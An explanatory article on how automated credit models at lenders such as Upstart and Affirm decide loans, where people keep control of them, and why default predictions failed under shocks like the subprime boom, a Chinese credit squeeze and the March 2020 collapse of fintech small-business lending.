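# Lending AI under economic shocks and manipulation, and how people keep control of it

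## How does an automated system decide on a loan, and where do people control it?

Automated lending is the use of software and statistical models to decide whether someone gets a loan, how large it can be and what it costs. Lenders have always had to judge in advance whether a borrower will repay. Credit scores turned part of that judgement into a number decades ago (the FICO score, still the American standard, dates from 1989), and a loan officer weighed the number along with the rest of the file. Software now does much of what the loan officer did, and at some lenders nearly all of it.

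Two American companies, Upstart and Affirm, have disclosed enough to show how this works in practice. More than 100 banks and credit unions lend through Upstart's marketplace with the help of its models. Affirm finances purchases at the checkout, usually for a few hundred dollars. Both companies have to sell their systems to investors and partners, so their performance figures deserve some suspicion, but they explain how the systems work in detail and mostly in plain terms.

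Upstart's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, puts the share of fully automated loans at 91% for 2024, up from 87% the year before. A release that Upstart (2026) issued in December still gives more than 90%. The company counts a personal loan as fully automated if it required no human involvement on Upstart's side between the first request for a rate and the final funding. It divides the number of these loans by the number of loans made. Both numbers exclude rejected applications, so 91% is not the share of all decisions that were automated. The figure also doesn't show what employees of the partner banks do.

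Affirm publishes no such percentage, but it handles too many transactions for people to review each one. In reply to a November 2025 letter from five US senators, it reported 134.1 million transactions in the year to June 2025, nearly all of them American, with an average order of $273. That is about 255 transactions a minute.

### One application, from form to funding

A woman applying for a personal loan through Upstart enters her income, job and education and agrees to a credit check. Upstart adds what it can learn from bank transactions, the local cost of living and how she fills in the application. Its model for underwriting (assessing a borrower's risk and setting the loan's terms) used more than 2,500 variables at the end of 2024. Many of these are combinations, such as reported savings divided by the loan amount, so the number of separate facts about her is smaller.

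Before any of this reaches the model, the software applies simple entry rules that the partner bank set in advance, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income. According to Upstart, which presents itself as the leading AI lender, these rules cause most of the denials on its platform.

Other models verify the applicant's identity and income, and one looks for people who are about to take out several loans at once. If the software cannot verify something, a credit analyst or fraud specialist takes the case and follows steps set by the software. Lenders run these checks in different orders. Affirm, for example, assesses fraud and credit risk at the same time.

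The model next estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that the applicant will fail to repay within a set period. Upstart estimates this for each period of the loan's term, along with the chance that she repays early, because early repayment reduces the interest the lender collects. A pricing model then combines the risk estimate with the bank's target return and its maximum annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan.

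A toy version shows how approval and price hang together. Let *p* be the probability of default, *t* the target return and *r* the interest rate. If the whole loan falls due after one year, and a borrower who defaults pays nothing at all, the lender earns its target on average when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1 + *t*

With a target return of 8%, an applicant with a 5% probability of default pays 13.7% interest. At 10% she pays 20%, and at 20% she pays 35%. Upstart's personal loans carry an APR of at most 35.99%, which under these assumptions an applicant reaches at a probability of default of about 20.6%. The target and the ceiling determine this approval cut-off, so nobody has to choose it directly. Upstart's real arithmetic is more complicated, because borrowers pay monthly and some defaulters pay part of what they owe, but a 2020 letter from the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, describes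 the same logic. According to the letter, the model at that time assigned a maximum loan amount and an interest rate, and the applicant was approved if the rate fell within the bank's programme.

She then picks an offer, signs and receives the money. The bank that formally makes the loan often does not keep it. Institutional investors bought 65% of the principal lent through Upstart in 2024, partner lenders kept 25%, and Upstart held the other 10%. Investors who took no part in the decision on her application therefore bear much of the risk.

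Affirm runs a shorter version of this sequence for every purchase. A new customer opens an account and proves her identity, and Affirm runs a soft credit check, which doesn't affect her credit score. *Affirm's underwriting approach and advantage* (Michalek, 2025) describes how machine-learning models calculate risk scores for that customer, purchase and merchant, and how a separate underwriting engine uses the scores and other factors to approve the loan and set payment plans, sometimes with a down payment. If Affirm turns a customer down, it emails her a notice explaining why, as US credit law requires. Some of the logic involves no prediction. For example, anyone with an overdue Affirm loan cannot take out another until she has caught up.

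### How data become a score

The oldest kind of lending model still in wide use is the scorecard. It gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up. Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

In an invented scorecard, *z* starts at −3, rises by 0.8 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and falls by 0.5 if she has held her job for five years. If neither applies, her probability of default is 4.7%. A missed payment raises it to 10%, or to 6.3% if she has also held her job for five years. Anyone can check the calculation by hand. The weakness is that a missed payment adds the same 0.8 for everybody, unless the designers thought of an exception and built it in.

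Tree-based models find such exceptions in the data. A decision tree sorts borrowers through a series of questions (Did she miss a payment? If so, are her savings below $500?) and gives each final group a separate estimate, so a missed payment can count heavily against someone with no savings and hardly at all against someone with plenty. A single tree is crude, and the usual remedy is gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

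A neural network passes the same inputs through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to them, and the last layer produces the probability. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match past repayments as closely as possible. A network may have many thousands of weights, and no single one has a meaning that a loan officer could interpret.

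Upstart's earlier models relied on logistic regression, while its recent ones use gradient boosting and neural networks. It had 23 variables at the end of 2014, and by the end of 2024 it had trained its personal-loan model on nearly 82 million repayment events. Not all lenders have made this shift. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, draws on interviews with people who work in German lending. It reports that rigid if-then rules still predominate there and that adaptive AI is not yet in wide use.

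Affirm took a further step in September 2026 with a new model built on a transformer, a kind of neural network that relates each item in a sequence to the others. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), the model is live at US checkouts and learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, while a credit score captures only summary measures. Such a measure may count three late payments during one bad winter the same as three spread over the past six months, even though the histories differ. Asianet Newsable's *AFRM Stock Rises Overnight* relays Affirm's own figures, which show 3.4% more completed purchases than in a control group and better performance on the extra loans than in a comparable expansion under the old models. The increase in completed purchases measures sales and doesn't show whether the loans will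 be repaid.

Large language models, which are also transformers, could help lenders with jobs such as pulling the figures out of a payslip or summarising a file for an underwriter, but there is little public evidence of how far they do so. Affirm's chief executive, Max Levchin, told CNBC that the new model can use a borrower's written explanation of a late payment (the bill went to an old address), which a traditional model would discard. His example describes a credit model that takes in text, and it does not establish that a chatbot-style system decides on anyone's loan. US bank regulators were planning a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative systems, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried in June 2026.

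### What makes a score good, and what it leaves out

A score can be accurate in its ranking, its calibration, or both. Ranking is how well a model orders borrowers from safer to riskier, even if its estimates are all too high or too low. A lender that has money for only half of its applicants and wants the safer half needs only good ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match the rates that occur. For example, among 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5%, about 50 should default. Lenders care about both, and Upstart told shareholders in its letter on 2025 that its business grows when its models get better at "separating and calibrating risk".

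A model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate how likely they are to default. Suppose every borrower's true probability of default is double the model's estimate. The ranking doesn't change, but the borrower from the toy example, who pays 13.7% on a predicted default rate of 5%, now has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the lender's average return on such loans drops from 8% to 2.3%. An economic shock can cause this kind of error, which is why Upstart regularly recalibrates its model to its latest assessment of the economy.

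Some of what matters about a borrower never gets into the data. Hard information is verifiable data, such as bank statements or the account balances and cash-flow trends that Affirm (2026) added to its underwriting in January. Soft information is what a loan officer learns through contact and judgement. A bank adviser told the Berlin researchers about parents on parental leave, to whom he would never have expected to be able to offer a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. Their reduced income was hard information, but the judgement that it did not make them bad borrowers was soft information and took a conversation to reach. Levchin's late-paying borrower falls between the two categories, because a loan officer would once have listened to her explanation, but now a model processes it and nobody has met her.

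### Three places where people keep control

The parental-leave case is an instance of the most visible kind of control, the review of single cases. Many German banks organise it as a traffic light. Green means approval and red means rejection, and front-desk staff have no authority to change either. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. The catch is that software chooses what the analyst sees. An applicant whom the system wrongly marks green or red will normally never reach her desk, however good her judgement is. (How good it is with the files that do arrive is a separate matter.)

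People also control lending through portfolio policy, meaning the cut-offs, prices and volume limits that apply to all applications. Upstart's partner banks, for example, set their own minimum credit scores, loan sizes and target returns. Changing these settings can have a large effect quickly. In the toy example, a bank that raises its target return from 8% to 12% lowers the highest probability of default it will accept from 20.6% to 17.6%, without changing the model. But policy cannot repair a bad ranking. If the model has begun to misrank safe and risky borrowers, a stricter cut-off reduces the number of loans, but the bank still uses the faulty ranking to choose who gets them.

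Repairing the ranking requires the authority to approve, change or withdraw the model itself. Affirm builds its models in-house, and Michalek describes a team of engineers who monitor and adjust them continuously. A bank on Upstart's platform has less control. Upstart (2020) explained in an application to the CFPB that all partners share one underwriting model, which every loan on the platform helps to train, and its annual report for 2024 still describes the models as shared. A partner can tighten its rules or leave, but it has no version of its own to retrain. An error in the shared model would also affect all the partners at once.

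### What it means to lose control

A lender has lost control of its lending system if it no longer knows what the system's decisions are based on, cannot tell when they have become wrong, or cannot change them in time. This can happen even with a system that has no goals and does not resist control, such as a scorecard. A bank can lose control of a scorecard if the employee who built it has retired and no one else understands the weights.

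The Berlin interviews suggest that the first of these failures already exists in a mild form. HIIG found that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the automated process, and that some employees did not know whether rules or AI produced the recommendations they saw. HIIG does not say how many, and this lack of knowledge is less serious in a clerk than in a risk department. But these banks mostly used if-then rules, which are the easiest kind of system to understand.

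It is hard to notice that lending decisions have gone wrong because months pass between granting a loan and knowing whether the borrower repaid it, a problem called label delay. Affirm may write a loan off once it is 120 days overdue, and the average life of its loans is about five months. Upstart's personal loans can run for five years. Early missed payments give some warning, but a model that goes wrong will approve many borrowers before the first of them misses a payment.

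US supervisors have started asking banks about changing AI decisions in time. Three unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) are pressing banks on human oversight of AI, "kill switches" that shut a system down, and who has the authority to intervene. The Fed declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond. At the time of the report, the examiners were gathering information and had issued no new rules. One of the three people said regulators also ask whether a bank has an exit plan in case of a safety breach in a vendor's system. A bank that rents its scoring model may need such a plan to keep making loans after a breach.

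## Why do default predictions fail when conditions change?

A lending model assumes that new borrowers will behave as past borrowers with similar records did. This assumption fails if the same record now goes with a different chance of default. A change in who applies can also cause trouble. The two changes do different kinds of damage, but both are forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

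Some notation keeps them apart. Let *x* stand for everything the lender records about an applicant, and let *y* be 1 if she defaults and 0 if she repays. The probability of meeting an applicant with record *x* and outcome *y* is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

The model estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability that an applicant with record *x* will default (*y*). P(*x*) describes the mix of applicants, and covariate shift occurs when this mix changes but P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. In concept drift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, whether or not the mix does.

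Take the invented scorecard again, which gives a probability of default of 4.7% to applicants without a missed payment and 10% to those with one. Suppose the lender starts advertising to people with debts, and the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 20% to 60%. The average default rate then rises from 5.8% to 7.9%. This is covariate shift. The scorecard is still right about each group, so its average prediction rises by the same amount, and the lender can see the extra risk and charge for it. (Covariate shift isn't always so harmless. A model that has seen few applicants of the new kind may have misjudged them all along, and the error starts to matter once there are many of them.)

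Suppose instead that the largest employer in the region announces it will close. The applicants' records look the same as last month's, but those with a missed payment now default 15% of the time, because fewer of them can afford to catch up. The scorecard still predicts 10%. This is concept drift, and the lender can't detect it from the application forms.

### Losing money with a correct ranking

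As with the doubled default rates in the earlier example, concept drift can leave a model's ranking intact and still cost the lender money. A break-even calculation shows which loans start to make a loss. Suppose a repaid loan earns 100 and a default costs 650. The expected profit on a loan with probability of default *p* is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 650 × *p* = 100 − 750*p*

Expected profit is zero at the break-even default rate, *p* = 13.3%. An applicant with a predicted rate of 10% is therefore worth approving, with an expected profit of 25.

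Then a recession raises every default rate by half. Her true rate is now 15%, and the same loan has an expected loss of 12.5. No applicant's rank has changed, but every applicant with a predicted rate between 8.9% and 13.3% still passes the cut-off and now loses the lender money on average.

If the lender knows the size of the shock, it can simply multiply all predictions by 1.5 or lower the cut-off from 13.3% to 8.9%. But the factor of 1.5 is hard to find out, because label delay means the repayment data needed to estimate it arrives late.

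### What the subprime models did not measure

In the toy recession, the borrowers' circumstances change. The link between records and defaults can also change because lenders behave differently. There is good evidence that this happened in the American market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records.

Lenders sold more and more of these mortgages for securitisation, in which a financial firm bundles loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a logistic regression to securitised loans from 1997 to 2000, when the securitised share averaged about 35%. The model predicted default within 24 months from the credit score, the interest rate, the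 type of loan, the borrower's documentation of income and assets, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They then applied the same model, unchanged, to loans from 2001 to 2006, when the share averaged about 70%.

The model predicted too few defaults, and its error grew as securitisation spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and smaller for loans with full documentation. As a check, the economists fitted a model to low-documentation loans from only part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. The errors in those predictions averaged about zero.

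The mix of borrowers also changed over these years. Loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to about 45% of the sample, while the average credit score rose from 611 to 636. But the model's inputs included both documentation level and credit score, so covariate shift alone does not easily explain why it predicted too few defaults.

Two other figures suggest how large such errors were. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?*, cite work by An and colleagues, who fitted a model to subprime loans from 2003 and found that it predicted roughly 40% too few defaults on loans from 2006. The actual default rate was therefore about two-thirds above the prediction, a larger error than the recession causes in the toy example. Rajan and colleagues note that in November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its model to predict about 60% more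 defaults on loans without documentation.

### How securitisation changed what lenders learned

Rajan and colleagues attribute the failed predictions to the loss of soft information, which banks have less incentive to collect when they sell more of their loans. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants with identical credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, ten will default. By interviewing all 100, a loan officer can identify six of the ten and turn them away. Each interview costs 20 and each avoided default saves 650, so a bank that keeps all of its loans spends 2,000 and saves 3,900. If it sells 35% of its loans, it still saves 2,535. If it sells 70%, it saves only 1,170, less than the interviews cost, because investors would have borne most of the losses.

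Investors would pay more for carefully screened loans, but they cannot verify what a loan officer learned in conversation, so they can only price the hard information in the file.

With interviews, four of the 94 people who get loans default, or 4.3%. Without interviews, 100 people get loans and ten default. The applicants and their files are the same, but the default rate among borrowers has more than doubled. A model trained on the earlier loans would have linked the lower rate to credit scores, even though the loan officers' interviews caused it. Lenders normally observe repayment only for the people they lend to, so the link they measure between files and defaults always depends partly on how they chose those people.

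The interest rates on the loans support this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that lenders based rates mostly on other things. By 2006 they explained almost 50%. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, about three times as fast for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, as for higher scores. More informative credit scores could also explain the closer link between scores and interest rates, but they should not have made a default model's errors grow.

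Use of the models therefore helped to undermine the relationship they had measured. Because investors and rating agencies relied on models that used only hard information, lenders lost their reason to collect the soft information that had kept defaults low. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relationships in past data can break down when people adapt to a new policy. It can happen without anyone falsifying anything, although deliberate gaming can make it worse. In the journal version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) write that lenders gained from making loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower.

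The 2009 paper gives two reasons to think that falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors. The model already underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. And when the economists refitted the model over a moving period and added the later change in each state's house prices, about half of the prediction error remained. That still leaves a large role for house prices. The study also had no data on how much each lender securitised, so it compares the whole market across years, and other gradual changes in those years could account for part of the remaining error.

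### The same failure after the subprime boom

Kiefer and Mayock, of the US deposit insurer FDIC and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, found that default models were still unreliable after 2008, when the private market for securitised subprime loans collapsed. This suggests that securitisation does not fully explain why the models fail.

Their data covered millions of mortgages of all kinds, including loans that banks kept. They fitted a model to the loans of a single year and used it to predict how many borrowers would default within 24 months among the loans of every year from 2004 to 2016. Repeating this for each of the 13 years gave 169 combinations, which they calculated separately for home purchases and refinancing. Their measure of error was

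100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

so −50 means that the model predicted half the defaults that occurred.

Predictions could be far off even when the training data was only a year off. The logistic regression trained on loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults on purchase loans from 2007, and more than 52% too few on refinancing. The model trained on loans from 2007 predicted 47% too many defaults on purchase loans from 2006, and 113% too many on refinancing. The errors were much larger over longer gaps. The 2007 model overpredicted defaults on purchase loans from 2015 by 363%, which in practice would mean turning away many safe borrowers.

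Covariate shift and concept drift also had opposite effects on the default rate of the 2007 purchase loans. Among the 2006 loans, 8.6% of borrowers defaulted. An error of −37% means that the model predicted a rate of about 7.4% for 2007, but 11.8% defaulted. The change in the mix of loans (covariate shift) lowered the predicted rate by about one percentage point, while the change in the link between records and defaults (concept drift) added more than four points to the actual rate.

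Better economic forecasts would have helped, but not enough. Kiefer and Mayock gave a second version of the model "perfect foresight", which meant it used the actual local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. No real lender has this information. The version trained on 2006 still missed 12% of the 2007 defaults on purchase loans and 32% of those on refinancing. After the crisis, the perfect-foresight model trained on 2009 overpredicted defaults for 2015 by 42% on purchase loans and 52% on refinancing. Predictions were much better when conditions stayed similar. Even without foresight, the model trained on purchase loans from 2012 had errors between −20% and 5% for the following four years.

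### Why the link moves

Kiefer and Mayock's explanation starts from the events that make people default. A borrower typically stops paying when she owes more than her home is worth, perhaps only if she also loses her job or runs short of cash. A lender can't observe these events in advance, so its model uses stand-ins such as the loan-to-value ratio. Suppose that owing more than the home is worth always raises the probability of default by the same amount, β. Let δ be how strongly the loan-to-value ratio predicts that this will happen. The weight on the ratio in a default model is then

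α = β × δ

Even if β never changes, α changes with δ, which depends on house prices. A borrower who put down almost no deposit soon gains equity when all homes rise in value, but she is the first to lose it when prices fall.

The researchers measured δ with a long-running American survey that follows the same households. Around 2000, households with a loan-to-value ratio ten percentage points higher were about one percentage point more likely to owe more than their home's value two years later. For households surveyed in 2009, the difference was 5.3 points. By contrast, mortgage payments as a share of income predicted their own later level about equally well throughout, so changing conditions don't affect every input equally.

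Such changes can also make a model rank borrowers in the wrong order. In Kiefer and Mayock's estimates for purchase loans from 2016, a borrower with a credit score between 750 and 800 and no down payment was safer, by about 1.7 percentage points, than one with a score between 650 and 700 who borrowed less than 60% of her home's value. In their estimates for 2007, the borrower with no down payment was riskier by about 4.8 points. (Adding average effects this way is only approximate in a logistic regression, but the reversal is large.) Raising every prediction by the same factor wouldn't correct the order of these two borrowers.

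### What more flexible models and more varied data achieved

The logistic regression might have failed because it was too rigid, so Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest. This machine-learning method builds many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their predictions. With the same perfect foresight, the random forest was usually less accurate than the regression.

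The result suggests that a flexible method will not solve the problem by itself, but the study tested only one method in one form. The forest classified each loan as a default or not, without giving a probability. A loan counted as a default if at least 70% of the 2,000 trees voted for it, a threshold the researchers had tuned on loans from 2004. They also trained each tree on equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans, a ratio far from the real one. These choices may have made the forest worse at predicting the number of defaults, although training on the raw data gave even poorer results. Mortgage records also contain few variables for a forest to use. The study did not test the gradient boosting and neural networks that Upstart uses, or anything like Upstart's 2,500 variables.

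Training on a variety of economic conditions helped logistic regression, the older method, but barely improved the random forest. Kiefer and Mayock trained models on all years except the one they wanted to predict. The logistic regression's errors generally became less extreme because the boom and the bust in the training data partly offset each other.

The gain for the regression has limits. A model that averages over good and bad years tends to be too pessimistic in the best years, and with perfect foresight the regression overpredicted defaults on refinancing loans from 2015 by 563%. The experiment also trained the model on the later crash to predict the defaults of 2005, when lenders had no recent national collapse in house prices to train on.

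### A Chinese lender in a credit squeeze

Machine learning did better in a study of an anonymous Chinese fintech company. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) follows about 344,000 personal loans that the company made between May and September 2017. That November, China's central bank unexpectedly published draft rules restricting the funding of such lenders. Credit became scarce, and many borrowers who had counted on rolling over their debts could not. The company's default rate rose by three percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level. All of the loans predated the draft rules, so the researchers could check how well scores from before the shock predicted defaults after it.

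They compared three ways of predicting default:

- the company's own score, which came from a decision-tree method that used 20 variables out of 300 candidates
- a logistic regression on the 13 of those variables that a bank would typically have, such as credit-card defaults and length of credit history
- a logistic regression on all 20, including the seven non-traditional ones, such as phone use and payments on the shopping site Taobao

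The main measure was how often a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to one who repays. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. Over the whole period, the company's score reached 64%, the regression on all 20 variables 61%, and the regression on bank data 59%, so none of them ranked borrowers very well.

After the shock, all three became worse at ranking, but the company's score widened its lead. Before the shock, its advantage over the bank-data regression came mainly from the non-traditional data. Afterwards, most of it came from the difference between the score and a regression on the same variables. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to machine learning, which can capture non-linear relations between variables. They also acknowledge that the company's staff drew on their experience to choose variables and weights,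 and that the company had more data to train on. The lead of three to five points therefore can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

In *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1.8 million loans from a Chinese online bank and similarly found that big data and machine learning predicted defaults better than a traditional approach, both in normal times and during shocks.

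### Do the American and Chinese results conflict?

Kiefer and Mayock found that machine learning coped worse with changing conditions, while Gambacorta and colleagues' Chinese study found that it coped better. The findings conflict mostly because the studies measured different things. Kiefer and Mayock tested calibration by comparing predicted with actual numbers of defaults, while Gambacorta and colleagues mostly tested ranking. In the toy recession, where a predicted default rate of 10% becomes an actual rate of 15%, the calibration measure would show an error of −33%, but the ranking measure would hardly change.

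Gambacorta and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to calibration. They compared the default rates each model had predicted for borrowers who defaulted in the two months before the shock with those it had predicted for borrowers who defaulted in the two months after. The company's score had predicted similar rates for both groups. The regressions had predicted slightly lower rates for the later defaulters, which the researchers read as a sign that these models had been too optimistic. The differences were small, around half a percentage point on predictions of about 24%.

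More importantly, a check that uses only data on defaulters cannot detect a general rise in defaults. If every default rate rises by 50%, there are 50% more defaulters at each predicted rate, so their distribution across predicted rates doesn't change. The company's score could pass this test and still badly underestimate how many borrowers would default.

The shocks also differed in size and length. The Chinese default rate rose by three percentage points and recovered within a year. Default rates on American purchase loans fell from almost 12% for loans made in 2007 to 1.4% for those made in 2015, and Kiefer and Mayock's longest comparisons span twelve years. They followed every mortgage for 24 months. The Chinese records end in October 2018, 13 to 17 months after the loans began, but this covers the full term of the four-fifths that ran for a year or less. Unsecured personal loans also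 do not depend directly on house prices, which caused many of the defaults in the American data.

The two studies can therefore both be right. The Chinese results make it plausible that richer data and more flexible models keep more of the borrower ranking intact through a short shock. But they give no reason to expect the predicted default rates to stay accurate, and a lender that compares those rates with a fixed break-even point needs accurate rates. The Chinese company didn't rely on its score alone either, and raised the minimum score it required for a loan after the new rules worsened credit conditions.

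## What happened to data-driven lenders in March 2020?

The Chinese company tightened its standards and kept lending, but many online lenders to small businesses in the United States stopped lending altogether when Covid-19 reached the country in March 2020. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, used an online marketplace's records to track the collapse day by day. They revised the working paper in November 2022 and had changed their explanation by the time it was published in a journal in 2025.

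The marketplace connects small businesses with dozens of fintech lenders (here, online lenders that take no deposits). In 2019 it handled about a tenth of American fintech lending to small businesses. It forwards each application to several lenders, 5.5 on average, and leaves them to price the risk. They decide mostly from hard information, such as the owner's credit score, the age and sales of the business, and three months of bank statements. The loans have no collateral, though the owner usually guarantees them personally. Offers in March 2019 averaged about $43,000 at an APR of 95%. Because the records include refusals as well as loans, the economists could tell a shortage of borrowers from a shortage of credit.

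### Applications doubled and offers collapsed

The economists' regressions imply these weekly averages:

| March 2020 | Applicants per business day | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 262 | 48% |
| 9–15 | 380 | 38% |
| 16–22 | 513 | 22% |
| 23–29 | 394 | 14% |

In the second week of March, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and applications surged. The chance of an offer was already falling, but so many businesses applied that the number receiving offers still rose, from roughly 126 a day to 146. By the last week, that number had fallen to about 57 a day. The number of loans paid out that week was 80.3% below its February level.

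Government aid affected demand, but too little to explain the collapse. Applications dropped when the White House proposed $500 billion for small businesses on 17 March, recovered when the Senate rejected the package on 20 March, and fell again once its passage became certain three days later. Applications still stayed above the March 2019 level on every business day of the month. The lenders also had no backlog, since the median time to answer an application stayed at one day.

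The applicants also looked safer than usual. Their average credit score was 671, up from 652 a year earlier, and their bank balances were 47% higher. But in a clear case of concept drift, a restaurant that was full until early March still had three months of good bank statements when it applied two weeks later with no customers.

### Two explanations from the same economists

In the 2022 version, Ben-David and colleagues argued that the lenders ran out of money. Fintech lenders get money by borrowing against loans they have already made or by selling loans to investors, and both sources can disappear when existing borrowers miss payments.

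At OnDeck, a listed small-business lender, the share of loans on which borrowers were not paying rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% three months later. Such a rise can reduce how much a lender is able to borrow. A hypothetical lender with $100 million in outstanding loans, whose creditors lend it 85 cents for every dollar of loans still being paid, could borrow $78.5 million at the first rate but only $66.3 million at the second. If it had already borrowed up to the limit, it would have to find about $12 million in cash before it could make any new loans. Securitisation can fail in a similar way. If too many loans in a pool go bad, repayments go to the investors instead of being used to buy new loans from the lender.

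In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) instead attribute the collapse to the lenders' models. They write in the abstract that the lenders "likely" stopped lending because of a greater risk that their models were miscalibrated. In a summary for the journal, Ben-David and colleagues write that lenders kept using their existing models, without adjusting them for the pandemic, until they recognised that the models were inadequate and halted lending. The researchers do not mention a shortage of funds in either text.

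Both versions study the same marketplace in the same month. In the 2022 version, the main alternative to the funding explanation was that lenders had assessed applicants individually and found more of them too risky. Ben-David and colleagues only briefly considered the possibility that a lender had lost confidence in its whole model, and they acknowledged that such a lender would behave just like one without funding. In the 2025 version, that loss of confidence is the main explanation. The change is easy to miss because they now use the new title and abstract for the working paper too.

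### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Loan terms hardly changed. For the same lender and applicants with similar records, the APR was roughly level until the last week of March, when it rose by about four percentage points, or 5% of its average at the start of the month. Loan sizes did not shrink. This slightly favours the model-failure explanation, because a model still using bank statements from before the lockdowns would produce the same result. But a lender that runs out of cash overnight also has no time to change its rates, and lenders sometimes refuse applicants rather than charge them more, because high rates attract the borrowers most likely to default.

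Some lenders did adjust to the shock. After 12 March, a restaurant's chance of an offer fell by about 18 percentage points more than it did for businesses in the comparison group. A state lockdown lowered the chance of an offer by around five percentage points in most estimates. OnDeck told investors it had suspended new loans to certain industries and tightened its underwriting. The claim that lenders left their models alone until they stopped lending is therefore too strong for at least some of them, although these adjustments explain little of the overall fall.

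The lenders also did not move towards safer applicants. The economists used January offers to estimate each applicant's normal chance of an offer, then compared applicants above and below 50%. In March, the chance fell by a similar proportion in both groups. Lenders with both money and confidence in their rankings could have raised their minimum scores, as the Chinese company did. This suggests that the lenders lacked money or confidence, but the result cannot show which.

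A typical lender accepted its usual share of applicants until that share suddenly dropped to almost nothing. One of the 25 most active lenders was inactive by 14 March, and many others followed soon after 17 March. Lenders could have stopped this suddenly because they ran out of money to lend or because managers switched the model off, so the way they left doesn't show why they left either.

Lenders with lower-scoring borrowers tended to leave first. This supports the funding explanation, since they probably had more missed payments and reached their borrowing limits sooner. However, three such lenders stayed into April, and although they had cut back heavily by 25 March, the relationship is not statistically significant when April is included. The riskiest loans also tend to have the most frequent payments, sometimes daily, so lenders making them would have been the first to notice that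 borrowers had stopped paying, and the first to doubt their models. The same missed payments could both cut off a lender's funding and show that its predictions were wrong.

The economists' most direct test, in 2022, compared different lenders' answers to the same application, so differences between applicants could not affect the result. In January and February 2020, a lender whose typical borrower had a credit score 50 points lower than another lender's was about 16 percentage points more likely to make an offer. After 12 March this difference almost disappeared. The economists concluded that safer lenders still had money and kept making offers to applicants whom riskier lenders refused. They thought this was hard to reconcile with distrust of the models, because safer lenders should have worried more about the new risk than riskier lenders did.

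The regression supports only the weaker conclusion that riskier lenders stopped being more willing to lend than safer ones. The estimates don't clearly show that safer lenders became more willing than riskier ones. The argument against model failure also holds only if all lenders had the same reasons to worry. If riskier lenders saw missed payments earlier, they had more reason to distrust their models.

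The companies' own disclosures point more clearly to a shortage of money. OnDeck's finance chief told investors that liquidity and funding had become the top priority. Kabbage, another small-business lender, had reportedly cut credit lines and, according to Bloomberg, said it was conserving cash. Its president told the *Financial Times* that Kabbage was liable for the performance of loans it had securitised, and that its customers had no revenue. Two classes of Kabbage notes traded in this period. The riskier notes fell from slightly above 100 at the start of March to 6.31 on 3 April, then recovered to 90 by mid-July. Hardly anyone was trading them in the spring, so the low price may reflect a shortage of buyers more than expected losses.

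Much of this evidence dates from late March or April, when many lenders had already left the marketplace. Most of these lenders are private companies, and the 2022 version does not show how much each could still borrow on the day it left. Direct evidence is stronger for funding problems than for model failure, at least among the companies that spoke publicly. Model failure is a plausible explanation for the rest, but the economists inferred it from the lenders' behaviour.

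The two explanations also overlap. Investors who buy loans without examining them rely on the lender's scores to judge what the loans are worth. If they stop trusting the scores, the lender can run out of money even while its managers still trust the model.

### Were the models really wrong?

The marketplace's records cover applications, offers and completed deals, but not repayments, so they can't be used to measure how far actual default rates differed from the models' predictions.

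Sudjianto, Kosoff and Bridgers (2020) wrote in *American Banker* during the downturn that the claims for machine-learning credit models were exaggerated and untested in a recession. The head of Fundera, another loan marketplace, told the *Wall Street Journal* that no model could predict whether a dollar lent that day would be repaid.

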